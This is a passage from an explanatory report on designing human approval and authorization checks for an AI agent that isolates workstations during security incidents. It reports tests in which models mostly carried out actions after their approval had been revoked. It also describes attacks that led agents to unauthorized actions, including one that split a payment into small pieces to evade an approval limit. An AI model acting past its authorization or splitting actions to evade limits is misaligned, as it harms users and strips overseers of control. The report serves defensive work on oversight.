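| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging it around the consequence may have helped further, but the evidence is weaker. After statistical adjustment, the interface arranged this way reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When violations depended on several linked steps, reviewers approved seven of 30 with either interface.

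The volunteers came from social media and weren't security analysts. They also saw far more bad requests than most reviewers do, which probably kept them alert. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare.

Even imperfect review makes a cap more effective. Suppose a fault flags 300 healthy workstations, an analyst reviews after every 20 isolations, and a refusal stops the agent. If she wrongly approves each further batch with probability *p*, the expected number of wrong isolations is

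20 × (1 − *p*<sup>15</sup>) / (1 − *p*).

At the lowest error rate in the experiment, 24.2%, the formula gives an average of 26 isolations. At the highest, 55%, it gives 44, and if she approves 90% of bad batches, it gives 159. The formula assumes that her decisions are independent, but an analyst who trusts the faulty rule at the first review will probably trust it at the second, so the agent may isolate all 300 more often than these averages suggest.

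Hossain and colleagues also used the software behind their interface as an automatic gate. Attacks that led to an unauthorized action fell from 52 of 120 to six for one agent, and from 58 to seven for another. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. The researchers recommend letting the gate decide clear cases and sending uncertain ones to a person, who is told what evidence is missing. The company's gate can count isolations exactly, so an analyst's time is better spent judging whether the machines are infected.

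#### Acting first and auditing afterwards

Some organizations rely on checking an agent's actions later. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on an October 2026 survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy percent now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Roughly three in ten would let an agent run a security investigation or change a live system with nobody checking its work. Eighty-four percent claimed to know how their AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes.

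*Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the security company Illumio published the survey, which covered 10 markets. Illumio has a commercial interest in the problem, as does Darktrace, whose own survey of security professionals suggests more caution. In Darktrace's survey, 14% allowed AI to take some remediation actions independently in their security operations centers, while 70% required human approval. The surveys don't necessarily conflict, since Illumio asked about AI decisions in general and Darktrace asked about security operations.

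Auditing isolations afterwards can work only if the record is complete. An analyst can't release a machine in the morning if she doesn't know that the agent isolated it, and she can't find the common cause of 20 mistakes if the log contains only 12 of them. A company that can't audit every action should therefore not let its agent alert someone and continue past the limit.

Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara told Zorz that companies often postpone restrictions until they understand an agent better, "but that day rarely comes." This is a good reason to set a provisional limit before the agent starts work and adjust it later.

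### Approvals that go out of date

A correct approval can become wrong before the agent uses it. Suppose an analyst approves 33 further isolations at 9:00, and at 9:20 the vendor withdraws the detection rule that prompted them. Some of the 33 machines are closed laptops that won't receive the order until the afternoon, when there is no longer a reason to isolate them.

Santos-Grueiro examined 17 published and since-fixed security flaws in three agent products. In 12, the agent did something the approval didn't cover. In the other five, an approval stayed in effect after the facts it depended on had changed, such as when someone rewrote a script after a user had approved it.

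Santos-Grueiro's remedy is commit-time authorization, which checks for a complete and current justification at the moment an action takes effect. For the isolation of workstation 0418, this would require the following:

- The analyst's approval is still in force.
- The facts behind it, such as the version of the detection rule, haven't changed.
- Any earlier step it depends on, such as a second analyst's review, is complete.
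- The request matches the approval exactly, including the action and the machine.
- The agent is still assigned to this incident.

All five conditions must hold for the same approval. Suppose the analyst approves a batch under version 7 of a rule. The vendor then issues version 8, and she approves a batch under that version but later withdraws her approval. A gate that checks each condition separately might allow an isolation under version 8, because the first approval is still in force and the second names the current version, even though neither approval meets both conditions.

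The agent can't be relied on to check whether it is still authorized. In tests, all five models mostly went ahead with unauthorized actions when nothing alerted them to a change, even if they could have looked it up. A timely notice prevented nearly all such actions by the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, but fewer by Qwen and Gemma. In the coding tests, a service that checked only the state of its target let through all 12 publications whose approval had been revoked, while a service with the complete check let through none. The complete check added less than a millisecond on average, so it would hardly slow an isolation.

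The guarantee covers only the facts that the policy lists as conditions. If the policy doesn't list the rule's version, the gate will keep accepting the approval after the rule changes.

### What an approval of another batch should cover

The analyst who reviews the first seven isolations in the outbreak of 40 shouldn't simply see a button that allows the rest. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, warns that "always allow" choices reduce fatigue but silently widen what the user trusts. A better approval might read:

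> Isolate up to 33 more workstations from the attached list, for four hours each, before 10:00. This approval ends if the vendor changes the detection rule or an analyst finds two healthy machines on the list.

A limit on the number of isolations matters even when the list of machines is exact, because the agent might release some machines and isolate them again. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested a similar gap with payments, using an attack that split one payment into small pieces because the policy allowed small payments without approval. The attack succeeded every time when there was no limit on the total, and never when there was one.

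Next to the request, the analyst should see its combined effect with earlier actions, for example that 38 of the 60 call-center workstations would be isolated, up from five. She should also see which detection rules flagged the machines and what anyone has found by examining them directly.

Before approving, she can examine five of the 40 flagged machines, chosen at random. The chance of finding all five infected would be about 2% if half of the 40 were healthy, and about 22% if a quarter were. Finding five infected machines is therefore good evidence against a batch that is mostly false alarms, but not against a mixed one. If she suspects a mixture, she can approve 15 isolations and take another sample before approving the remaining 18.

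People seem willing to set narrower permissions when the software offers them. In *Options, Not Clicks*, participants granted permissions with a defined scope 46.3% of the time when using the new interface, about 3.5 times as often as with the ordinary one. The company could offer a few prepared choices, such as the next 10 machines or only those in one office, so that an analyst under pressure doesn't have to write the conditions herself.

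The extra 33 isolations should be counted separately from the usual seven an hour so that the agent can still respond to an unrelated infection elsewhere. Any of the 33 it hasn't used by 10:00 expire.
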